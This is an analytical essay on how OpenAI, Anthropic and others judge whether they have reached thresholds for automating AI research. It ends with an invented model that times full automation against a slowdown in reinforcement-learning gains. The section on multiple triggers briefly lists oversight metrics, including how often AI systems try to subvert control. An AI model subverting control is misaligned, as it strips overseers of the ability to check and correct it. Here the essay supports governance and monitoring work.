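Forecasters can redefine a milestone when its definition causes problems, as the AI Futures Project has done. AI companies have less freedom because they have written thresholds for automated research into public goals and safety policies, and someone must eventually decide whether a company has reached them. In autumn 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached one of its goals, and Anthropic announced that it had met one of its safety thresholds. How each company decided this is a good test of whether a gradual process has recognisable steps.

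### OpenAI's automated research intern

In autumn 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026. It defined an intern as a system that can handle clearly specified research tasks "under human direction", including ones that would take a skilled researcher several days. On September 6, OpenAI announced that it had reached the goal "according to our measurements".

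OpenAI did not say what success rate would count, or which of its measurements settled the question. The definition fits a system that occasionally finishes a three-day task as well as one that finishes nine out of ten. The announcement does contain plenty of evidence that researchers rely on agents. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges its customers, and researchers were running more experiments each than at any time since tracking began in January 2025. (OpenAI also had much more compute by then.)

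Udinmwen reports that in November agents were completing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. If the risk of failure is the same in every hour, an agent that completes a three-hour task 46% of the time would complete 24 hours of work, or three working days, only 0.2% of the time (0.46⁸). Real success rates may fall more slowly, but the calculation shows why the words "under human direction" matter. If a researcher checks the work every three hours and corrects any mistakes, the same agent can finish the task. OpenAI can then reasonably say that it has an intern, though a sceptic could reasonably object that the researcher is doing the hard part.

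One crossing in OpenAI's data has a fairly clear date. Before June 2026, agents ran for fewer hours in total than the research staff worked. By mid-August they ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. But nobody knows how much an hour of agent time is worth compared with an hour of a researcher's time, so we can learn little about research from this crossing.

OpenAI's next goal is an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes this as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input or supervision, though OpenAI still expects people to supervise it. The main difference from the intern is that the system would choose the research questions, which OpenAI says its staff still do. It will be harder to judge whether OpenAI has reached this goal, because the value of a research question may not be clear for a year.

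### Anthropic's factor of two

Anthropic's threshold concerns the pace of progress. An earlier wording required AI to compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year. Under the policy in force since July 2026, as Cotra paraphrases it, the threshold is crossed if Anthropic observes or expects progress in overall capabilities at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to AI research, and if it is plausible that the automation of research is the cause rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

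The new baseline matters because progress had already sped up around the time developers turned to RL. A company measured against the 2018–2024 pace might have come close to the threshold just by adopting reasoning models. The new wording makes that unlikely, but Anthropic now has to decide when AI began to contribute "much".

"Twice as fast" is also ambiguous. METR estimated that Anthropic's overall pace had doubled and that AI caused most of the increase. If that is enough, Anthropic has met both conditions, and Cotra concluded in early November that it had. If AI has to double the pace by itself, the same estimates imply a progress multiplier of 1.7, which falls short. Anthropic used this second comparison in August, when it did not yet believe that its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

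*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces Anthropic's position through the documents for its stock market listing. Those documents and the outside assessments contain six judgements made over three months.

| Date in 2026 | Source | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| August 14 | Anthropic's risk report | AI speeds up research, but not yet by a factor of 2 |
| Early November | Anthropic's amended prospectus | The company "may imminently meet" the threshold |
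| November 5 | METR | Models from July had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold |
| November 6 | Cotra | Anthropic appears to have crossed the threshold already |
| November 9 | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met the threshold, though the assessment is uncertain |
| November 10 | Anthropic's second amendment | The company has met the threshold, judging by its overall pace and the models it expects |

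Zinner points out that the last two judgements can both be true, since one is about a single model and the other about where the company's research is going. Because the policy uses the word "expect", Anthropic could determine that it had met the threshold without identifying any existing model that did.

METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but also thought the models had plausibly crossed the threshold. These views are compatible because an early warning is useful only if it comes before the danger. Almost four months passed between the date of those models and Anthropic's determination, enough time for nearly eight months of progress if research was moving at twice the old pace.

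An earlier case shows that a company can reach the right conclusion for poor reasons. In February, Anthropic judged the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research to be very low. METR agreed in its May review, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone, which included the flawed staff survey. METR was persuaded by evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. Anthropic might have been just as reassured by the same survey if the model had been more capable.

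### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, has tracked AI self-improvement since April 2025, as the essay *The Gentle Singularity; the Fast Takeoff* notes. A model reaches "High", one of two levels in the April 2025 version, if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. OpenAI must then have stronger security in place.

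A model can reach "Critical" in two ways. It can be a superhuman research scientist, or it can produce a generation's worth of improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months. At this level the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

Judging whether a model has reached High requires estimating what researchers would achieve today with the tools they had in 2024. A growing share of them joined after 2024 and have never done the job at this company without later tools, and even those who joined earlier have to guess. Building an AI intern wouldn't settle whether the threshold had been crossed either. An intern needs much more direction than a mid-career engineer, but a researcher can run several agents at once, which could make up for the difference.

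The measurable route to Critical has a different problem, which is delay. If "several months" means three, then before OpenAI could confirm the level, it would make as much progress as it would have made in about 15 months at the 2024 pace. An earlier warning would have to come from the other route, which requires someone to decide what makes a research scientist superhuman.

Google DeepMind has its own levels for the automation and the acceleration of AI research. FutureSearch reports that the company lists both as not reached for Gemini 4 Argon, and estimates about a 30% chance that the company will report reaching one by late 2027. Anthropic and Google use different definitions, so their announcements don't show which company is further ahead.

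### Tests that are too easy or too hard

Tests of a model's abilities could in principle give a warning before the pace of progress changes. They are most useful for ruling things out. If a model can't finish a day-long programming task, it can't do a research engineer's job. Passing doesn't prove that it can, because the test leaves out most of the job. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity blogger's commentary, reports that by August models were passing Anthropic's best task-based evaluations, which therefore no longer ruled anything out. The company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less conviction.

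METR had the same difficulty with Claude Mythos Preview. Only five of its 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more, The Decoder reports. A model with an even chance of completing each of those five would complete at most one or at least four of them three times out of eight, and so look much worse or much better than it is. METR therefore stopped giving precise time horizons above 16 hours.

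In their November update, Kinniment and colleagues used a broader set of tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, the new tasks include much longer ones and more open-ended ones. METR had to estimate how long the longest tasks would take people, which adds another source of error.

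In one open-ended task, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These results are good evidence that judgement still lags behind coding. As a warning system, however, a test on which every model scores zero has much the same weakness as one on which every model scores 100%. The first useful design could come from the next model or be years away, and scores of zero don't show which. Such tests also need expert graders, so METR can't repeat them thousands of times as it could with a test that a program scores.

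### Late evidence and interested judges

The pace of progress is closer to what the thresholds are about, but it takes time to measure. If a company's pace doubles in January and it needs six months of new models to be sure, by July it will have made a year's worth of progress at the old pace. In its May review, METR recommended that Anthropic report evidence that could serve as an earlier indicator. Anthropic's November determination includes a forecast about unreleased models, but outsiders can't check it until those models exist.

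In each case the company also makes the official judgement about itself. It has an incentive to announce early that it has reached a goal, and to delay announcing that it has met a threshold that brings burdensome duties. Anthropic's announcement went against the second incentive. The setting may have helped, since investors can sue a company that leaves a serious risk out of a prospectus.

Outside reviewers can catch mistakes, as METR did with the staff survey, but the terms of their access determine how much they can tell the public. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's November assessment, while METR could disclose any redactions and whether any findings depended on the missing material. Readers therefore know that important evidence exists, but most must trust METR's interpretation of it.

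In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for revealing alarming information it could have withheld. He was moderately reassured, but even he had to presume that the company hadn't silently left out the worst. OpenAI argues that the law should require companies to publicly track their progress towards self-improving AI. That would make it harder for them to stop publishing when the numbers become embarrassing, although they could still disagree about what the numbers mean.

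### Why commit to a threshold that is hard to recognise?

A company is under the most pressure to continue when it has just built a model that speeds up its research. Slowing down at that point means giving up an advantage that its competitors may soon have. Employees and outsiders can hold the company to a threshold it wrote earlier. METR, for example, could tell Anthropic that it had plausibly crossed a threshold only because Anthropic had already set one.

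A company can still change its threshold, as Anthropic did four months before determining that it had met it. But Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the updated threshold, so critics can compare the two versions. A company that promised only to "take appropriate care" could lower its standards without changing the wording of its promise.

A threshold can also be useful when no one knows exactly when it was crossed. Suppose that tightening security too early would cost a company $100 million, and that doing it too late would cause $900 million of expected harm. Acting early is then the better choice if the chance that the company has crossed the line is above 10%. It would be enough that the line had plausibly been crossed, so the company would not need to settle whether the true multiplier is 1.9 or 2.1. It would, however, need to state in advance how much uncertainty it will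 accept, which a threshold that must be "met" leaves unspecified.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI acted on uncertain evidence of this kind, though about a different danger. It restricted work on its Astra model to more secure research environments because of preliminary signs that the model might have critical hacking abilities. The following week, the computing power allocated to RL work on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but researchers moved to other models, which made up for about 85% of the decline.

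That outcome is acceptable if the danger comes from one model. For a threshold about the pace of AI research, it would largely defeat the purpose, because the company would use the freed chips to keep making progress elsewhere. A response to such a threshold has to cover all of the company's research.

### Several triggers instead of one

If a single threshold is hard to locate, a company can set several and attach a smaller response to each. Chan and colleagues, most of them from GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, propose fourteen metrics that could support this approach. Some measure how far AI has taken over research. These include the number of human researchers, how they spend their time, and the share of spending that goes to capital such as chips rather than to labour. Others measure how fast AI is improving and whether safety research is keeping up.

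A third group of metrics concerns the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation can widen the gap by producing more work to check and by leaving people who no longer write code without the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors. It can also narrow the gap if researchers use the time they save to check more work, or if AI helps them check. The metrics include how often AI influences high-stakes decisions, how many errors reviewers turn out to have missed, and how often AI systems try to subvert control.

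These metrics remain useful even when models pass every test, because they describe the company and not only its models. But any one of them can be misleading on its own. For example, the capital share of spending rises when AI replaces researchers or when chips become more expensive. If the time researchers spend coding falls sharply in the same year, automation is the more likely explanation.

Chan and colleagues propose what to measure. A company would still have to choose the triggers, and an invented set might look like this.

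| Sign | Response |
|---|---|
| AI recommends which large training runs to start | A senior employee approves each run and records the reasons |
| A later check finds that reviewers missed more than 5% of serious errors by AI | Every change to critical code needs a second reviewer |
| Researchers spend under a tenth of their time on coding and running experiments | An outside evaluator tests how well the company monitors its agents |
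| Progress stays at 1.5 times the old pace for six months | The company tightens security and informs the government |

With a graded scheme, a mistake about any one threshold does less harm. If the company notices six months late that progress has sped up, it may already have improved its code review and had its monitoring tested. The triggers also don't have to come in a fixed order, so the scheme would still work if AI learned to choose experiments before it mastered the hardest coding.

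Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect sensitive figures, such as how companies divide their compute, through confidential reports and perhaps combine them into industry totals. Outside organisations could estimate staff numbers and compute from public sources, and build software that records how researchers spend their time.

More triggers also mean more false alarms. If each of fourteen metrics had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm in a given year, at least one would occur in 51% of years, and companies and regulators would soon learn to ignore them. Two or more metrics would give false alarms in only 15% of years. Chan and colleagues recommend reading the metrics in combination, and would be especially concerned if AI took part in more high-stakes decisions while its work also showed more defects. But waiting for a second sign delays the response to a real problem,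 so it makes sense to require a second sign only for expensive measures such as a pause in training.

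## One forecast worked with two dates and with gradual speedup

A company can set triggers without predicting when they will be met, but a forecaster has to give dates in advance. I use a small invented model to illustrate how much those dates depend on partial automation. I chose its numbers for easy arithmetic, so its results are not predictions.

The variable p measures AI progress from today onward, in years of progress at the historical rate. A calendar year at the usual pace adds 1 to p, and a year at double that pace adds 2. The best score on Epoch AI's index rose by 14 points a year between 2024 and 2026, so each unit of p would correspond to 14 points on that index.

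Full R&D automation needs p = 3. The gains from RL flatten after 1.5 calendar years, when RL compute can no longer outgrow total compute. The base rate, or how fast AI would improve without help from AI, then drops from 1 to 0.6. A rate of 0.6 would be about 8 points a year on the index, a little more than the 6 points a year that models without reasoning gained. Nobody knows how large the real drop would be, because RL's share of the recent gains is hard to isolate.

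AI's help multiplies the base rate by the progress multiplier, m, which depends on how far AI has come:

pace of progress = base rate × m(p)

### Three curves for AI's help

On a flat curve, m stays at 1 until full automation. AI makes 1.5 years' worth of progress before the flattening. The remaining 1.5 years' worth takes 1.5 ÷ 0.6 = 2.5 years, so full automation comes after 4.0 years.

On a shallow curve, m = 1 + p/3. AI's help grows from nothing today to a doubling of the pace at full automation. Because the pace keeps changing, one has to split the path into tiny gains in p, divide each gain by the pace at that point, and add up the resulting times. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes this sum as an integral. With a base rate of 1 throughout, it comes to

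3 × ln(1 + 3/3) = 3 × ln 2 ≈ 2.08 years

The flattening begins after 1.5 of those years. The remaining work would have taken another 0.58 years, but at 0.6 times the speed it takes 0.97 years, so full automation comes after about 2.5 years.

On a steep curve, m = 1 + p, and m rises from 1 to 4. The same calculation gives ln 4, or about 1.4 years. On this curve, full automation comes about six weeks before the flattening.

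The table shows how many months each year's worth of progress takes (the figures are rounded).

| | Flat curve | Shallow curve | Steep curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| p from 0 to 1 | 12 | 10.4 | 8.3 |
| p from 1 to 2 | 16 | 8.3 | 4.9 |
| p from 2 to 3 | 20 | 10.9 | 3.5 |
| Months to full automation | 48 | 29.6 | 16.6 |
| Months to flattening | 18 | 18 | 18 |

Every column has the same flattening date and requires the same amount of progress, but the winner of the race changes because it also depends on how much partial automation speeds up research over time. The two-date race leaves out this speedup curve and is the special case in which partial automation adds nothing.

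A careful forecaster could allow for the speedup before giving an automation date. The two dates might then be right, but readers couldn't see the assumption that determined their order.

### Why the early part of the curve matters most

For automation to come before the flattening, three years' worth of progress has to happen in 1.5 calendar years, so AI's help must at least double the average pace over that time. If m starts at 1 and rises linearly with progress, it has to reach about 3.5 at full automation for the two to happen at the same time.

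How far the base rate falls affects the dates but not the order, since the fall happens only after the flattening. If the base rate fell to 0.4 instead of 0.6, full automation would take 5.3 years on the flat curve and 2.9 on the shallow one.

Because the multiplier is averaged over time, a low multiplier early on is hard to make up for later. Suppose the share of research that AI does instantly rises in proportion to p and reaches 100% at p = 3. Under Amdahl's law, with nothing else limiting the pace, m is 1.5 at p = 1 and 3 at p = 2, and then grows without limit. Full automation takes exactly 1.5 years. It takes slightly less time on the steep curve, even though m never exceeds 4 there, because m is already 2 at p = 1.

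Published forecasts are sensitive to the same thing. According to the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the blogger titotal found the bug that had helped inflate the AI 2027 model's early speedups. Fixing it alone made the median date for the superhuman coder nine months later. That fix and other corrections and improvements, most of them prompted by titotal and another critic, moved one version of the forecast from August 2027 to November 2029.

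### Late bottlenecks and early spurts

Supporters of the bottleneck view would draw a curve that stays near 1 almost to the end. Suppose m is 1 until p reaches 2.7, then jumps to 4 as AI takes over the last slow tasks. Progress reaches 2.7 after 3.5 years and the last 0.3 takes only six or seven weeks, so full automation comes after about 3.6 years. Even an infinite multiplier at the end couldn't bring that below 3.5 years. The two-date answer of 4.0 years is therefore off by at most six months, and it gets the order right.

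The order stays the same as long as the bottleneck lasts until at least p = 1.5. By then 1.5 years have passed and the gains from RL have flattened, so any later speedup in AI research doesn't affect the order.

AI's help could also start early and then stall. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at improving some parts of model training than others, which they think is likely to cause temporary "growth spurts". A spurt can end because some improvements have a low limit. Software that uses 50% of a chip's capacity, for example, can become at most twice as efficient. A bottleneck elsewhere in the process can also end one.

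If m in the invented model follows the steep curve until p = 1 and then stays at 2, full automation takes 1.8 years instead of 1.4. The two curves are identical for the first eight months, until m flattens, so no measurement during that time could distinguish them.

### When the flattening is gradual

The gains from RL may flatten gradually. If the base rate instead falls linearly from 1 to 0.6 over two years, starting six months from now, the midpoint is still at 1.5 years and the automation dates hardly change. Full automation still takes 4.0 years on the flat curve and 2.5 years on the shallow one, and comes about five weeks later on the steep one.

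But whether automation or flattening comes first now depends on what counts as the flattening date. If it is the start of the slide, flattening comes first on all three curves. If it is the end, automation comes first on the steep curve and, by less than two weeks, on the shallow one.

Forecasters also need to agree on which moment the 1.5-year estimate refers to. If the two-year slide only begins then, full automation on the flat curve takes 3.3 years instead of 4.0.

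### Adding a milestone

We can add a milestone at p = 2, perhaps AI that writes all the code for experiments but still needs people to choose which experiments to run. With the original sudden flattening, the dates in months are as follows.

| Curve | Milestone | Full automation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 28 | 48 | 20 |
| Bottleneck until p = 2.7 | 28 | 43.5 | 15.5 |
| Shallow | 18.6 | 29.6 | 10.9 |
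| Steep | 13.2 | 16.6 | 3.5 |

A company that waits for the milestone before preparing for full automation would have 20 months on the flat curve but only about 15 weeks on the steep one. The remaining progress is the same on both curves, so describing the milestone as "two thirds of the way" doesn't show how much time is left.

The milestone is still useful because the date it arrives is evidence about the curve. If it arrives at 13 months, the forecaster should conclude that AI is helping a great deal and expect full automation soon. If it arrives at 28 months, AI has helped little so far, but that doesn't rule out a late jump. The flat curve and the bottleneck curve reach the milestone on the same day but reach full automation four and a half months apart.

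### What the model leaves out

The model's most important omission is the time it takes to build the next AI. In the model, every small gain in p speeds up research immediately. Ord calls the time to go around the feedback loop between AI and AI research the "generation time" and considers it a neglected parameter. Ord shows that progress can approach infinity at a finite date only if the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero.

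Much less extreme results also depend on it. If the company follows the steep curve but gets a new internal model only every six months, m stays fixed in between, and progress is 0.5 after six months, 1.25 after a year and about 2.4 at the flattening. Full automation then takes 1.8 years instead of 1.4 and loses the race. If new models arrive every three months, which is roughly how long Forethought thinks it takes to train a leading model, full automation takes just under 1.6 years and still loses narrowly.

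The model also assumes that improvements never get harder to find. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that more automation may be needed just to maintain the current pace. Suppose that, as p rises, the rate without AI's help falls to 1/(1 + p/3) of its original level. On the shallow curve, this exactly cancels AI's help, and full automation again takes 4.0 years. By the end, research would be moving twice as fast as it would without AI, but no faster than at the start.

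Finally, the model has one flattening date for all skills, and AI can't postpone it. It is also uncertain whether p = 3 is enough for full automation. If p = 4 is needed, reaching it would take about 1.7 years on the steep curve, and the curve would flatten before then.

### A procedure for forecasters

The curve to estimate is the progress multiplier as a function of capability, from today to full automation. A forecaster can proceed as follows.

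1. Divide the years of progress still needed by the years until the flattening. The result is the average multiplier that automation needs to come first, which is 2 in the invented model. If it is below 1, automation comes first even without AI's help. If it is higher than any multiplier that seems plausible before full automation, flattening comes first. In either case, two dates are enough to give the order.

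2. Otherwise, estimate today's multiplier, for example with AI 2027's question of how many weeks of progress without any post-2024 AI would match one week with it. The base rate must leave out AI's help, or the forecast will count that help twice. For example, METR's estimates for Anthropic imply a doubled pace and a multiplier of 1.7. Taking the doubled pace as the base rate and multiplying it by 1.7 would give 3.4 times the old pace.

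3. Estimate how quickly the multiplier rises, using the same measure at several dates. METR's simpler timelines model suggests repeated uplift studies, comparisons of older and newer models on the same work, and counts of how many things AI takes over each year. Cunningham and colleagues would also ask companies what share of technical advances AI produces and how much compute they spend on running AI for research. They found no public data on the latter.

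4. Test the curve on earlier dates, and write down what it predicts for the next few months. After the AI Futures Project fixed its bug, its model gave a much more plausible history of AI's past speedups. Running the model backwards before publication might have exposed the problem.

5. Calculate the dates with a flat curve, the best estimate and the steepest plausible curve. If all three give the same order and the dates are close enough for the decision at hand, publish two dates. If they don't, publish the curve as well.

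Data on the rise are scarce. Epoch AI has built a quarterly series for one software repository by having AI judges estimate how long the contributors' work would have taken without AI, but warns that the series is not causal evidence. Kwa gives figures for Anthropic, where code output per person in the last quarter of 2025 was 2.5 times its earlier level. It was 5.8 times that level in the next quarter and 8 times in the quarter after. Under the earlier formulas for coding, compute and bigger training runs, these figures correspond to multipliers of about 1.2, 1.4 and 1.5.

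Suppose the invented model starts in spring 2026 with a multiplier of 1.5, and the multiplier keeps rising with p at its average rate over those quarters. Full automation then takes 1.4 years and comes before the flattening. If AI-written code needs 1.83 times as many lines for the same work, the multipliers shrink to about 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, and full automation takes 1.6 years, which puts it after the flattening.

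By October 2026, the first version predicts a multiplier of about 1.8 and the second about 1.6. METR's evidence implies 1.7 but is compatible with anything from about 1.2 to 2.1, so it can't show which version is better. But the two versions' dates for full automation are only about ten weeks apart. If the invented requirement and flattening date were real estimates, that gap would be too small to matter to a company deciding whether its safeguards have to be ready in eighteen months or in four years, though a plan that depends on which event comes first would need better data.
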